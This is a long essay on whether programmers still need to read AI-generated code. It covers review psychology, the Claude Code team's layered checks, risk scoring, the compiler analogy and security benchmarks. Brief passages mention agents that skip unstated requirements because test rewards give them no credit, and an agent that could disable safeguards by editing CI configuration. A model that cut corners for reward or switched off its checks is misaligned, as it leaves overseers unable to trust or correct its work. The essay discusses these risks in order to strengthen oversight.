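In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with a model than without one. Programmers who write a change by hand have to understand the code first, or the change will fail. If a generated change has already passed its tests, reviewers can approve it without understanding it, and nothing will reveal that they didn't. They have to judge their own understanding, which people do badly. In one experiment, students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers.

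Spinellis adds that faults in generated code are harder to see. People make mistakes because they are tired, overconfident or confused, and a reviewer who thinks differently has a chance of noticing. A model generates likely text, so its faulty code looks much like correct code. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) similarly argues that a model can turn a misunderstanding into fluent code. In the online shop, an agent's mistake about midnight would be written in tidy code, whereas a confused developer might have left a clumsy line that made a colleague ask a question.

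This is plausible, but the psychological studies behind it concern household devices and other kinds of automation, so experiments on how many faults reviewers catch are a better test. The argument could also support reading less code, because an hour of reading finds fewer faults if they are hard to see. Spinellis concludes that reviewers should be more vigilant, but StrongDM's team could accept Spinellis's description of reviewers and spend the hour on more scenarios instead.

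Better models would make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones might be harder to spot, and reviewers who seldom find anything tend to stop looking carefully. Even if reviewers catch a smaller share, fewer mistakes could reach customers. Suppose a model makes ten mistakes in every hundred changes and reviewers catch half, so five get through. If a better model makes two and reviewers miss both, only two get through.

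### Code that people can understand if they need to

Nina Panickssery, an AI safety researcher, considers whether people could understand the code at all. A model may quickly build 90% of a program but leave the programmer stuck on the last bug fixes, speed improvements and extra features, because the code is too messy and long-winded for either the person or the model to work with easily. Panickssery still thinks putting speed first is often the right decision, especially as models improve.

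Some programmers avoid getting stuck by never losing track of the code. In *Read the code*, Reece describes reading everything that AI helps to write, and says it would be hard to keep improving an app without having its basic architecture in mind. Reece also says skimming the code takes hardly any time, though skimming 50,000 lines would presumably take longer.

Panickssery traces part of the problem to how developers train models. In one common method, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for each success. A computer can easily check whether code passes its tests, but scoring whether a person could build on that code later is much harder. *TestJack* (2026) describes a related effect, in which agents may recognise an unstated requirement and still skip it, because test-based rewards give no credit for behaviour that no test covers. If this is right, models can become much better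 at producing working programs without becoming equally good at writing readable ones.

With better models, people will probably get stuck on the last tenth less often, since a new model can often fix code that an old one couldn't. But Panickssery also wants code to be intelligible so that at least some people can check what AI systems produce and step in when an automated system goes wrong, and this reason applies even when models program better than people do. Asking a model to explain the code is only a partial substitute, because the people checking the model's work would then be relying on a model's account of it. Human checking matters more as models take on more important work, including writing the code that researchers use to study AI.

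Requiring that people be able to understand the code is a weaker demand than requiring them to read every change. A company could meet it by having a few experts read a sample of the code, or by rewarding models for writing plainly. But the surest way to find out whether people can understand a program is to have somebody try, so a company that never reads its code may not notice when the code becomes unintelligible.

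### A team's shared picture of its system

Edward Yang, who works on PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, thinks that review within a team should now be mainly about getting people to agree. *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* gives the example of overly defensive code. Models often add unnecessary checks, such as checking that a value is a number when the rest of the system already guarantees it. If Yang only wanted to remove the check, passing the review comment straight to Claude Code would be enough. But the comment is for the colleague who submitted the change, and who either did not read the code or did not know about the guarantee. Once the two agree, the colleague can have the model fix similar problems without involving Yang.

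Yang does not want to spend more time reading, and will tell a model to try again until the change is obviously correct. In a later post, *Read Less, Steer More*, Yang (2026) advises junior programmers who want to understand every line to treat the model as a very fast typist, telling it exactly what they want and challenging anything that doesn't make sense, so that by the end the code is nearly as familiar as if they had typed it.

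Ronacher (2026), in *The Tower Keeps Rising*, explains how teams used to keep this shared picture without trying. To change a colleague's storage code, a programmer usually had to read it and ask questions, and sometimes both found they had forgotten why it worked as it did. With agents, one person can add a new way to log in while another rebuilds the database, without either having to talk to the other. Each change may be reasonable, but the software keeps growing after the team has stopped understanding it. O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* makes much the same point about missing requirements, which used to be found when a reviewer or tester ran into a case nobody had described.

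Goedecke would reply that nobody fully understands a very large system, and that engineers working on such systems have always had partly wrong theories of them. That is a good reason not to demand complete understanding from anyone, but it is less reassuring when the members of a team each understand a different part and no longer tell each other what they know.

Yang argues that the team has to remember what the system should do, partly because models have no memory and must rediscover the system every time. Better memory would weaken that premise, and teams already write instruction files for agents to read at the start of each session. But better memory would not settle disagreements between the people who decide what the software is for. They could settle those without reading a diff, by discussing specifications or by programming in pairs, as Anthropic now encourages its engineers to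 do. A team that gives up code review has to arrange these conversations deliberately, though, and forgetting to do so causes no immediate failures.

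## The view that reading should depend on risk

Many teams accept part of each view and decide for each change whether a person needs to read the code. On this view, every change must be checked and someone must be responsible for it, but having a person read every line is only one way to check it.

Understanding Data's *AI Code Review* argues that a team which tries to read everything spreads its attention evenly over changes with very unequal consequences. Tired reviewers then give a change to code that moves money no more attention than a routine library update. The article estimates that roughly a third of changes can safely merge on a risk check and passing tests, leaving people to read the rest.

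### How the Claude Code team checks a change

Claude writes about 90% of the code in Claude Code. In the October 2026 account by Wang, the team calls "did a human read the code?" an imprecise stand-in for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. A typical change goes through these layers:

1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter. A second agent, starting afresh without the first one's working history, reviews the diff.
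2. Automatic checks run on the pull request, including tests on the different kinds of computer that Claude Code supports. Any failure blocks the merge.
3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the author sees only those that survive.
4. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier, which sorts changes by risk, decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve.
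6. The change joins a queue, where the checks run again on the newest version of the code. This can catch two changes that work separately but not together.
7. After the merge, new features start behind a flag, a switch that turns them off without a new release. Anthropic's staff use them first, and the public gets them gradually. The author and an engineer on call watch for trouble.

Some parts of the code always need human review. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's commentary on the process, lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure the automatic checks. An agent that could change those files without human review could switch off most of the other safeguards. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes the same precaution at another company, which treats the script that identifies high-risk changes as high-risk too.

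In the Claude Code process, an agent's approval never counts as human approval. By the time the classifier flags a change for human review, agents have already reviewed it several times, and another agent review would add little. All of these reviewers are Claude, as paddo points out, and copies of one model tend to miss the same things. Three reviewers that each miss one fault in five would together miss only one in 125 (1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5) if their misses were unrelated, but still one in five if they all missed the same faults.

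On paddo's own projects, models from other companies reviewed changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of the 51 reviews found a serious bug. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, so the true rate could be very different. Adding a second company's model would probably help, but a model still couldn't be held responsible for the change afterwards. The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it", meaning that whoever merges a change is responsible for it.

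Wang wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person may be the author, meaning the engineer who asked Claude for the change. Agarwal and colleagues found the same ambiguity on GitHub. The other company is stricter about high-risk changes, which need approval from a human who didn't write them. Either a human or an AI reviewer can approve low-risk changes there.

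The automated layers have also had problems. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. According to paddo, the team also turns every past incident into a test for the reviewer and drops any change to the reviewer that doesn't raise its score.

Anthropic now sells much of this process to other companies. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced the automated reviewer in March 2026, when approval was, in Anthropic's words, "still a human call" (quoted in Osmani, 2026, *The Code Nobody Reads*). That November, *Introducing Claude Ship* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Claude could approve routine changes itself where a team's policy allowed it. GitHub had given its own agent, Copilot, a similar power in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude Ship*).

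A settings file then determines how much code people still read. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for the new feature, gives the example of requiring two people to approve changes to billing code. It also warns that if the policy requires one person, the author can be that person, and that if it requires none, a change written by a bot can merge without anyone having looked at it. It adds that a policy can let Claude approve a change that no person or agent has reviewed. A team that chose these settings carelessly would unintentionally have something close to a software factory.

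### Merges, reverts and incidents

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. The team uses the rates of reverts and incidents as a check. Wang argues that if either rises, the team has only moved people's time from reading code to repairing it.

A lower revert rate can still mean more reverts in total. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 50 of them, or 5%. If it then merges 2,000 and reverts 3%, the rate has fallen by 40%, but the number of reverts has risen to 60. That is a good result for a team producing twice as much. But the team had no comparison group, and better models or an easier mix of changes could also have lowered the rate.

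The Claude Code team can also handle a bad change by turning off the change's feature flag or merging a fix on top of it, and neither necessarily counts as a revert. A team's revert rate could therefore fall because it put more features behind flags, even if it made just as many mistakes.

Slow or hidden harm may never show up in the figure. Before a team reverts a change, somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is the best repair. One bug that paddo's second reviewer caught would have let one user read another user's files, and the victim would have seen no error message. Other faults show up only after newer code depends on the faulty part, so engineers patch it because removing it would break too much. If a program becomes a little harder to change every week, there may be no single change to revert.

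Comparing agent-approved changes with human-approved ones can mislead in a different way, because the agents may be approving safer changes to begin with. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a system that automatically approves changes it classes as low-risk. Meta reverted these a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate, but Vaughan points out that the system had already filtered out the changes most likely to cause trouble. ZURB's *intercom ai approved code ships five times faster with fewer reverts* reports that AI-approved changes at Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, also had a lower revert rate than human-approved ones, which similar filtering could explain.

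These results suggest that companies can identify safe changes fairly well, but they don't show whether a human reader would have made those changes even safer. A company could test this by randomly assigning low-risk changes to a person or an agent for review and comparing what went wrong over the following year.

### Working without a complete picture

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlighted another of the team's claims, that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. In *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, the anonymous commentator claudenews (2026) objected that managing without such a model most of the time doesn't mean nobody needs one. The commentator also asked how the team would notice when Claude, which both writes and explains the code, was confidently wrong.

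The modest version of the claim is surely right. Goedecke made the same point about large systems that people wrote by hand. But someone had usually understood each part of those systems, if only while writing it, whereas an agent's change can be merged without anyone ever having understood it.

Osmani (2026), who co-wrote the Claude Code team's account, describes in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* approving a feature for marking favourites after the tests passed and it seemed to work in a browser. A couple of days later, Osmani wanted to adjust what happened when a user tapped the icon, but couldn't explain how the feature worked and had to go through it step by step. This did little harm because the problem was cosmetic and nobody was waiting. An engineer who discovered during an outage that they couldn't explain the code would be in a much worse position.

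By most measures the favourites feature was a low-risk change, and it more or less worked. A process that scores the risk of each change separately will let many such changes through unread. Each decision not to read may be reasonable, but together they can leave a team with a program it doesn't know.

### Scoring four changes

A team's sorting rule can be a scoring system. In this invented example, the team scores each change from 1 to 3 on each of three questions: how much damage a fault could do, how hard that damage would be to undo, and how long the fault would take to show up. A change that totals 3 or 4 needs no human reader, one that totals 5 or 6 needs one reader, and one that totals 7 or more needs two.

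| Change | Damage | Hard to undo | Slow to show | Total | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correction to the user guide | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | None |
| A new page layout | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | None |
| A change to the login check | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Two |
| A change to the update mechanism | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | Two |

A wrong sentence in a user guide may mislead people for weeks, but it does little harm and takes a minute to correct. A broken layout may cost some sales, but anyone who opens the page can see it. If a login check lets the wrong people in, nobody complains, and restoring the old code does not bring back stolen data. A fault in an update mechanism may stay hidden until the next update fails to arrive, and by then the company can't send the fix as an update.

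The size of a change doesn't affect its risk score. Changing `<` to `<=` in a login check would need two readers, while the same edit to the online shop's discount rule would probably need none. The shop would then release the discount rule with the fault about midnight in London still in it, and fix it once a customer in California complained. Most people who hold the middle view would accept that.

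Osmani has moved towards this view. Two years ago Osmani told programmers to review every line that AI generated. *The Code Nobody Reads* now says that people needn't read all the code, although every change still needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to ship it. The typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Osmani writes that nobody carefully reads eight times as much. Osmani helps build a coding tool and admits to not being neutral.

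Osmani says that how soon a team can stop reading code depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss. The table covers only the second. Stannard's parser would score high, but its collection of real commands probably checks it better than a human reader would. A high score therefore means that a change needs a strong check, though not necessarily a human reader.

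A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to understand a change to know how risky it is. paddo's bug with other users' files came from the way the program handled slashes in file names. A change to that code could easily look like tidying, and a rule based on where files are stored would miss it unless somebody had already marked that part of the program as sensitive. Even documentation can be risky, because agents take instructions from text files. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) says that the command that lets Claude open and look after a pull request won't commit changes to such files, so a person has to commit them separately.

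A classifier that reads the change itself will do better than a list of files. Its job is also easier than a full review, because it only has to detect whether a change might affect who can log in, not judge whether the new code is correct. It can send uncertain cases to a person. But if the agent that wrote the change missed its effect on security, a classifier built on a similar model may miss it too.

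People can measure how often this happens by reading a random sample of the changes that the classifier let through. If they read 300 and find none that should have gone to a person, they can be about 95% confident that the true share is below 1% (roughly 3 ÷ 300), assuming they would recognise a risky change when they saw one. That limit may still be too high for a very large codebase. Anthropic's main shared codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, took in more than 30,000 changes a day in September 2026, and 1% of 30,000 is 300 a day.

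The company with the high-risk script already labels each change that only an AI reviewer approved and uses the labels in a weekly retrospective. Something like this seems necessary for the middle view to work, so people would have to keep reading some low-risk code to know that it is low-risk.

### Who answers for unread code

Anthropic's course *ai in the pr review loop* tells software teams to require approval from a code owner, the person or group responsible for the part of the program being changed. People then mainly judge whether the change achieves the plan's purpose and whether its risk is acceptable. But an owner can approve a change without judging anything. Osmani mentions an engineer, two weeks into a job at a big company, who wrote about spending whole days pressing enter on code that nobody read.

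Some rules require a person to read code written with AI. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, accepts such code, but its guidance makes the human who submits a change responsible for reviewing all of it. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their work. The guidance forbids AI agents to add this line, because only a human can legally make the certification. The line identifies who is responsible for the code, though the kernel's maintainers can't easily tell whether that person read it.

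The Zig programming language project goes further. By late 2025 its code of conduct banned contributors from using language models for pull requests, bug reports or comments, even if the code is good. One argument for such a ban is that volunteers review a newcomer's work partly to train a future colleague, and they don't get that benefit if a model wrote the code.

Aviation has sorted software by risk for decades. DO-178C, a December 2011 standard that American and European regulators accept for software on aircraft, has five levels based on how much harm a failure could do. At the top three, developers must show through review or analysis that the source code meets its detailed requirements, and at the top two, someone other than the author must do that check. The fourth level, for minor failures, doesn't require it.

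In practice this means that people must read the most critical code. DO-178C lets a tool replace a person, but if nobody checks the tool's output, the developer must first qualify the tool by showing that it is reliable. That would be hard with a language model. Osmani notes that the approach used to certify earlier code generators won't work for a model, whose output can change from one run to the next.

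Two new European laws make someone responsible for software without requiring a person to read its code. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since 10 December 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027, when they will have to assess security risks, regularly test and review the product's security, and distribute updates securely, though they may choose who or what does the reviewing.

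The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A person injured by defective software can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The maker of a hospital's dosing software could therefore be liable even if three engineers had read every line, and leaving the code unread wouldn't by itself make the maker liable. If the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove a defect, a court can presume one, provided the person shows that a defect is likely. So a manufacturer gains little by arguing that nobody could have understood the code.

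The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so a customer who misses a discount can't claim under it. Both laws also largely exempt volunteers who give away open-source software outside a business. Engineers in Kerner's survey most often held the person who requested a change accountable for it, but a court applying these laws would usually hold the company that sold the product responsible.

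### Where the three views disagree about the facts

The three views differ partly over how much risk people should accept in exchange for speed. But they also make different assumptions about questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Is a language model enough like a compiler that programmers can work from the specification and ignore the code? People who have stopped reading mostly assume that it is, or soon will be.
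- How often is generated code wrong or insecure? If faults are rare and cheap to repair, reading every change is hard to justify.
- How many faults do human readers catch, and does a model's explanation help them? The case for reading is weaker if careful readers miss most faults.
- Can tests and machine-checked proofs find what a reader would have found, including requirements that nobody wrote down?
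- Can a team keep changing software that none of its members understand? Naur thought not, and Goedecke has done it.
- Do developers who stop reading code lose the ability to judge it? The middle view depends on this more than the others, because it saves people for the hardest changes.
- Does code for building and studying AI systems need closer reading than other code, given that a fault there could give researchers a false picture of how safe a model is?

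## Whether a language model is a layer of abstraction like a compiler

A compiler turns source code into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. Few programmers look at machine code, and many people who have stopped reading source code think they are only extending this habit. In February 2026 the app developer Steve Troughton-Smith wrote that people would stop reviewing models' code just as they don't audit their compiler's output, and that "these agents are the new compilers, and prompting them is the new programming" (quoted in Fabisevich, 2026, *Read The Code (Sometimes)*).

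Reece replied that compilers are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Reece added that programmers can be confident the machine code is correct, and that a compiler never decides how an app is designed. A model could overcome one of these objections and still fail on the others, though people often treat them as one.

### How programmers came to trust Fortran

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote in machine code or in assembly language, which gives each machine instruction a short name. John Backus then led a team at IBM that built a compiler for a new language, Fortran. Backus (1981) writes in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that most programmers doubted, with good reason, that compiled programs could run fast enough. Earlier systems of this kind had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten, and enthusiasts had advertised some of them as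 having "almost human abilities" to understand their users.

The Fortran team thought the language might fail if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, so it put most of its effort into making the compiler's output efficient. The team's programmers read that output themselves, and it often astonished them. They sometimes took strange code for a mistake and saw only after careful study that it was right.

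IBM released the Fortran compiler in April 1957, when it still had many bugs. Customers reported them, and the team sent correction cards to every site. A year later, a survey of 26 sites found that more than half used Fortran for most of their problems.

This history partly supports Troughton-Smith, because the sceptics were wrong and programmers came to rely on the compiler before it was perfect. But Fortran had a 51-page manual that described what each kind of statement did. If a program misbehaved, a customer could use the manual to work out whether the program or the compiler was at fault, and IBM could then correct the compiler for everybody.

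### Repeatable output

The weakest objection is that language models are nondeterministic. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* describes a compiler that chooses at random which of the processor's storage slots should hold each number. It would produce a different file every time, but the programs would still work. The essay also shows that turning off the randomness in a model's choice of words makes it repeatable, with the model telling the same one-sentence story about a broken robot on every run. But a repeatable model that used midnight in London instead of midnight in the customer's time zone would make the same mistake every time it wrote the code for the online shop's discount.

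*But LLMs are not deterministic!* defends the compiler analogy by pointing out that engineers have always built reliable systems from unpredictable parts. For example, programs already run several tasks at once, even though nobody can predict which will finish first. This answers the complaint about randomness well, but it depends on somebody being able to tell when the finished system works correctly.

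Repeatability still has some value. *LLM-as-Compiler Is a Metaphor Your Codebase Can't Survive* (2026) warns that even with the randomness turned off, reordering the instructions in a prompt can produce different code, and the provider may change the model at any time. Programmers can delete a compiled file and expect to rebuild the same one, but they can't count on this with a module that a model wrote from a prompt.

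Most teams avoid this problem by keeping the generated code and building on it, and the prompts matter much less once the code exists. With a compiler, by contrast, they keep the source code and treat the compiled file as disposable. So a team that stores and edits its agents' code is still treating that code as the real program, even if nobody reads it.

### Output that does what the input says

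Compilers sometimes translate programs incorrectly. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

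One compiler, CompCert, did much better than the others. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria had written it together with a machine-checked proof. The proof shows that when CompCert successfully compiles a program whose behavior the C language defines, the compiled program does only what the source code allows. Csmith found bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. But by early 2011, it had used about six years of processor time without finding any wrong code from the version then in development.

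Even CompCert would have compiled the shop's `<` faithfully, and the discount would have ended a day early. CompCert's proof covers the translation, and the programmer is still responsible for the source code itself.

Most programmers use compilers that have no such proof, and they rarely meet a compiler bug in ordinary work. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* explains that when a program behaves oddly, the programmer is much more likely to have misunderstood the language than to have found a compiler bug. Programmers can therefore look for the mistake in the source code and ignore the machine code. Someone who works only from prompts doesn't know whether the mistake is in the prompt or in what the model did with it.

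Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) tested whether models preserve meaning when the input is already code. An engineer at the security company asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds one to a whole number into Python. All three produced the obvious translation, and none included a note that the languages treat very large numbers differently. On most computers, the largest number the C function can accept is 2,147,483,647. Adding one to it in C has no defined result, so the program might crash or produce a negative number, whereas Python returns 2,147,483,648.

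I think this example is weaker than it looks. The C standard allows anything to happen at that point, so Python's result doesn't contradict it, and the two functions return the same result wherever C defines one. The original programmer may have relied on one compiler's behavior, but another C compiler could have broken that program too.

The same article has a more worrying example. Vendetect, a tool for finding copied code, crashed on a user's files, and the user asked Claude to fix it. Claude attributed the crash to a function that called itself repeatedly, and rewrote that function. The crash stopped, but Vendetect then produced no output and failed its tests. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the user's computer treated as the same name. A compiler could not have made this mistake, because compilers aren't used to work out why a program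 crashes. Coding agents do a much broader job than compilers, and it is harder to say what preserving the meaning would involve in that job.

Compilers also fail when programmers need something that their language can't express. Code that checks a secret key should take the same time whatever the key is, or an attacker can learn about the key by timing the code. Most languages give programmers no way to request this, so a compiled program can produce correct answers and still leak the key. Trail of Bits has extended LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, so that programmers can request consistent timing.

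A model can also write a compiler, which programmers then use like any other. *An LLM generated C compiler* (Jones, 2026) describes trying one of about 100,000 lines. The compiler did well on small, correct programs but very badly at detecting programs that broke C's rules. At least one of its optimisations did nothing, although it contained code for it. Developers can fix such faults one by one and run the same tests on every new version. It is harder to build trust this way in a model that writes a different program for each request.

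### What the input leaves open

Suppose the owner of the online shop tells an agent, "Customers can cancel an order within 24 hours." The sentence does not specify when the 24 hours start, what happens if the parcel has already shipped, or who counts as the customer when several people share an account.

One agent might write program A, which counts from when the customer placed the order, allows cancellation after dispatch, and accepts requests only from the person who ordered. Another might write program B, which counts from when the payment cleared, refuses once the parcel has left, and accepts requests from anyone on the account. Take an order placed at 10:00 on Monday, with the payment clearing at 15:00:

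| Request to cancel | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer, Tuesday 08:00, parcel still in the warehouse | Cancels | Cancels |
| The buyer, Tuesday 09:30, parcel left at 09:00 | Cancels, after 23.5 hours | Refuses, because the parcel has left |
| The buyer, Tuesday 12:00, parcel delayed in the warehouse | Refuses, after 26 hours | Cancels, after 21 hours |
| A colleague on the same account, Monday 16:00, parcel still in the warehouse | Refuses | Cancels |

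A strict reader might say that program B breaks the rule by refusing after dispatch, but many shop owners would intend that refusal. Both programs would pass a test based on the first row. If the shop regenerated its code from the same sentence, it might switch from A to B, and the cancellation policy would change for customers without anyone having decided to change it.

Three questions with two possible answers each allow eight different programs (2 × 2 × 2). Ten allow 1,024, and building a real shop involves far more than ten.

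Programming languages also leave some things open. C does not fix the order in which a program works out the values it passes to a function, so two correct compilers can differ. But the C standard lists this order among the things it leaves open, and careful programmers avoid depending on it. Nobody has listed what the sentence about cancellations leaves open.

In the late 1970s, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* to the idea that people would have less to do if machines took instructions in ordinary language. He argued that explaining what one wants is also work, and that changing how people and machines communicate can create more work for both. He considered formal notation a privilege because a few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense, while ordinary language makes it easy to produce "statements the nonsense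 of which is not obvious".

Early Fortran users at Westinghouse benefited from such rules. When they gave the compiler a test program in April 1957, it printed a message that a particular statement was missing a comma. An agent given an incomplete rule about cancellations may instead choose an answer and carry on without reporting the gap.

Dijkstra also suspected that machines that took instructions in ordinary language would be as difficult to build as to use, but he was too pessimistic about using them. Fabisevich describes making a retirement planner with his wife Colleen, who can't code but has experience of financial modelling. She noticed that the planner never showed them retiring before 2040, even if they won the lottery. She suggested asking the model for its assumptions, and it listed 15, including that they wouldn't want to retire before 2040. They corrected the planner without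 looking at the code.

This supports the view that people can work above the code. But she found the assumption because it produced an absurd result. If the planner had assumed slightly too high a return on their savings, its answers would have looked reasonable. They also relied on the model to list its assumptions accurately.

*DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) suggests a compromise in which people and a model together develop a small, precise language for one subject, and the model then translates ordinary requests into it. The shop's owner could read a line such as "cancel until 24 hours after payment, unless dispatched" without reading the program that enforces it. Developing the language takes some experimenting, though.

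### A manager and a programmer

People who reject the compiler analogy sometimes say that using an agent is more like managing a programmer. Managers have long given vague instructions and accepted software without reading it. This comparison fits agents better than the compiler analogy does, because programmers, like agents, make design decisions and can ask what the manager meant.

But the comparison with managers is a weaker argument for leaving code unread. Managers could ignore the code because the programmer who wrote it understood it and a colleague had usually reviewed it. They also learned over the years which programmers to trust, and could hold them responsible. If agents both write and review the code, the manager may be the only person involved.

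Trail of Bits recommends reviewing a model's work thoroughly, as if a junior developer new to the codebase had written it. That advice dates from December 2025, and a more experienced programmer may now be a fairer comparison. But Microsoft and Google required review of experienced programmers' code too.

### Skipping source code altogether

If nobody reads source code, a model might as well write machine code directly. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* quotes Elon Musk telling staff at his company xAI that by the end of 2026 "the AI will just create the binary directly", meaning a file of machine code that is ready to run. Musk also said that AI could produce a more efficient binary than any compiler could. By August he was describing direct creation of binaries as the next step after source code had become like assembly language, according to Sina Finance's *马斯克：源代码即将变得和汇编语言一样*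 (2026). In December 2026 the leading coding agents still mostly write source code.

Models can already work at this level on a small scale. On llmtobinary's demonstration site *an AI writes the machine code*, a model writes programs byte by byte for an imaginary processor designed for the purpose. In *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, Chacón Sartori (2026) ran a more demanding test with an ordinary type of processor. Six models received small programs as only ones and zeros, with a request such as changing "smaller than" to "greater than". They had to specify which bits to change without using tools, and hidden tests then ran the edited program.

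Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 491 of 500 attempts when it had only the bits and, in some cases, information about the source code. Having no source code made little difference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 48% of attempts with only the bits, but 98% when it also had a readable listing of the instructions. The other four models succeeded in at most 38% even with the listing. A year earlier, *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (2025) had reported low success rates when models translated source code into assembly language.

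These results make Musk's prediction more plausible than it sounds, though the programs were only about 1,500 bytes long and no task required changing more than 49 bytes. They also show why source code may remain useful to models. DeepSeek's model wrote 49,516 tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, to solve one task from the bits alone. It needed only 3,730 with the readable listing.

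Ten of Claude's 11 failures across the whole experiment differed from the compiler's version by a single bit. One bit can determine whether a comparison allows for negative numbers. A program with that bit wrong could work for years until it had to compare a negative number, and few people could spot the mistake by reading ones and zeros. Machine code also runs on only one family of processors, so a company would need a separate version for each family.

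People could still recover readable source code from software shipped only as machine code. Volunteers have long rebuilt the source code of video games from the finished programs by hand, and in 2026 hobbyists used AI to do it. The work suits agents because a computer can check the rebuilt code against the original game, so the hobbyists don't have to trust the model's translation. They can't recover the original programmers' comments, though, because a finished program normally doesn't contain them.

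### What a model would have to guarantee

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) describes a language that puts a model inside a compiler, which makes the compiler analogy almost literally true. The programmer writes only a formal specification. The model writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and a separate tool checks the proof. The model must also prove that the specification allows exactly one output for each valid input.

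To specify a program that finds the largest number in a list, for example, the programmer writes that the result must be in the list and that no number in the list may be larger. Without the second condition any number in the list would do, and Djinnlang would reject the specification. In symbols, the rule against ambiguity is:

∀x, o₁, o₂: pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

Here pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and q(x, o) means that the specification allows output o for that input. Under the formula, the specification can therefore allow at most one output for each valid input. A second rule, ∀x: pre(x) ⇒ ∃o: q(x, o), requires at least one allowed output for each valid input, which excludes contradictory specifications.

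The sentence about cancellations would fail the first rule because it allows both "cancel" and "refuse" when x is the buyer's request at noon on Tuesday. Before Djinnlang produced any program, somebody would have to decide when the 24 hours start. After that, the model could write the code in any way, and rewriting it could not change the policy.

Henniger and colleagues conclude that there is then "almost never a need to read" the code. But the guarantee covers only a program's outputs. The model could still write code that runs very slowly on certain inputs or reveals a secret through how long it takes to run. A bug in the proof checker could also cause it to accept an incorrect program. People still have to read the specification, which can mislead them because it looks like ordinary code. For example, an "if" without an "else" leaves the other case unspecified, rather than telling the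 program to do nothing as it would in ordinary code.

The analogy doesn't strictly require proofs, since Fortran's users had none. It does require a specification whose meaning people agree on, and a model that departs from it so rarely that programmers look for faults in the specification first. New versions of the model would also have to keep the program's behaviour the same. A team could test this by editing the specification to fix every fault and regenerating the code, without ever reading the code. For example, the owner of the shop would add to the specification that the 24 hours start when the payment clears, and nothing else about the shop would change.

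## How often generated code is wrong or insecure

If models seldom make mistakes, human readers have little to catch. The most direct way to measure how often models make mistakes is to test their code before any reviewer has corrected it. Researchers have done this mostly for security flaws, which can stay in working software for years because nothing visibly breaks.

### Code that works but isn't safe

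Suppose an agent adds a page to the online shop where customers can look up a past order. The page's URL ends in the order number, so the customer who placed order 1041 visits `/orders/1041`. A test logs in as that customer, opens the page, and passes because the right goods and delivery address appear.

Suppose a customer changes the order number in the address bar from 1041 to 1042. If the code checks only that the customer is logged in, it displays a stranger's order, including their name and home address. Anyone with an account could collect every order in the shop by counting upwards. The agent left out the one line that would have compared the order's owner with the person requesting it. Honest customers won't report the problem, because they only follow links to their own orders.

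A reviewer who asked whose order the page was showing would quickly spot the gap. A test that logged in as one customer and requested another's order could also find it, but in both cases somebody has to think of the attack.

Security benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way, apply this distinction. The agent is given only a description of what the code should do. Hidden tests then check whether the code works and whether it withstands a set of prepared attacks. Code that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

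### What the security benchmarks found

An early benchmark, *BaxBench* (2025), combined 28 kinds of web service with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. Even the best of the 11 models it tested, which are now far out of date, rarely produced code that was both correct and secure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's attacks succeeded against around half of the working programs.

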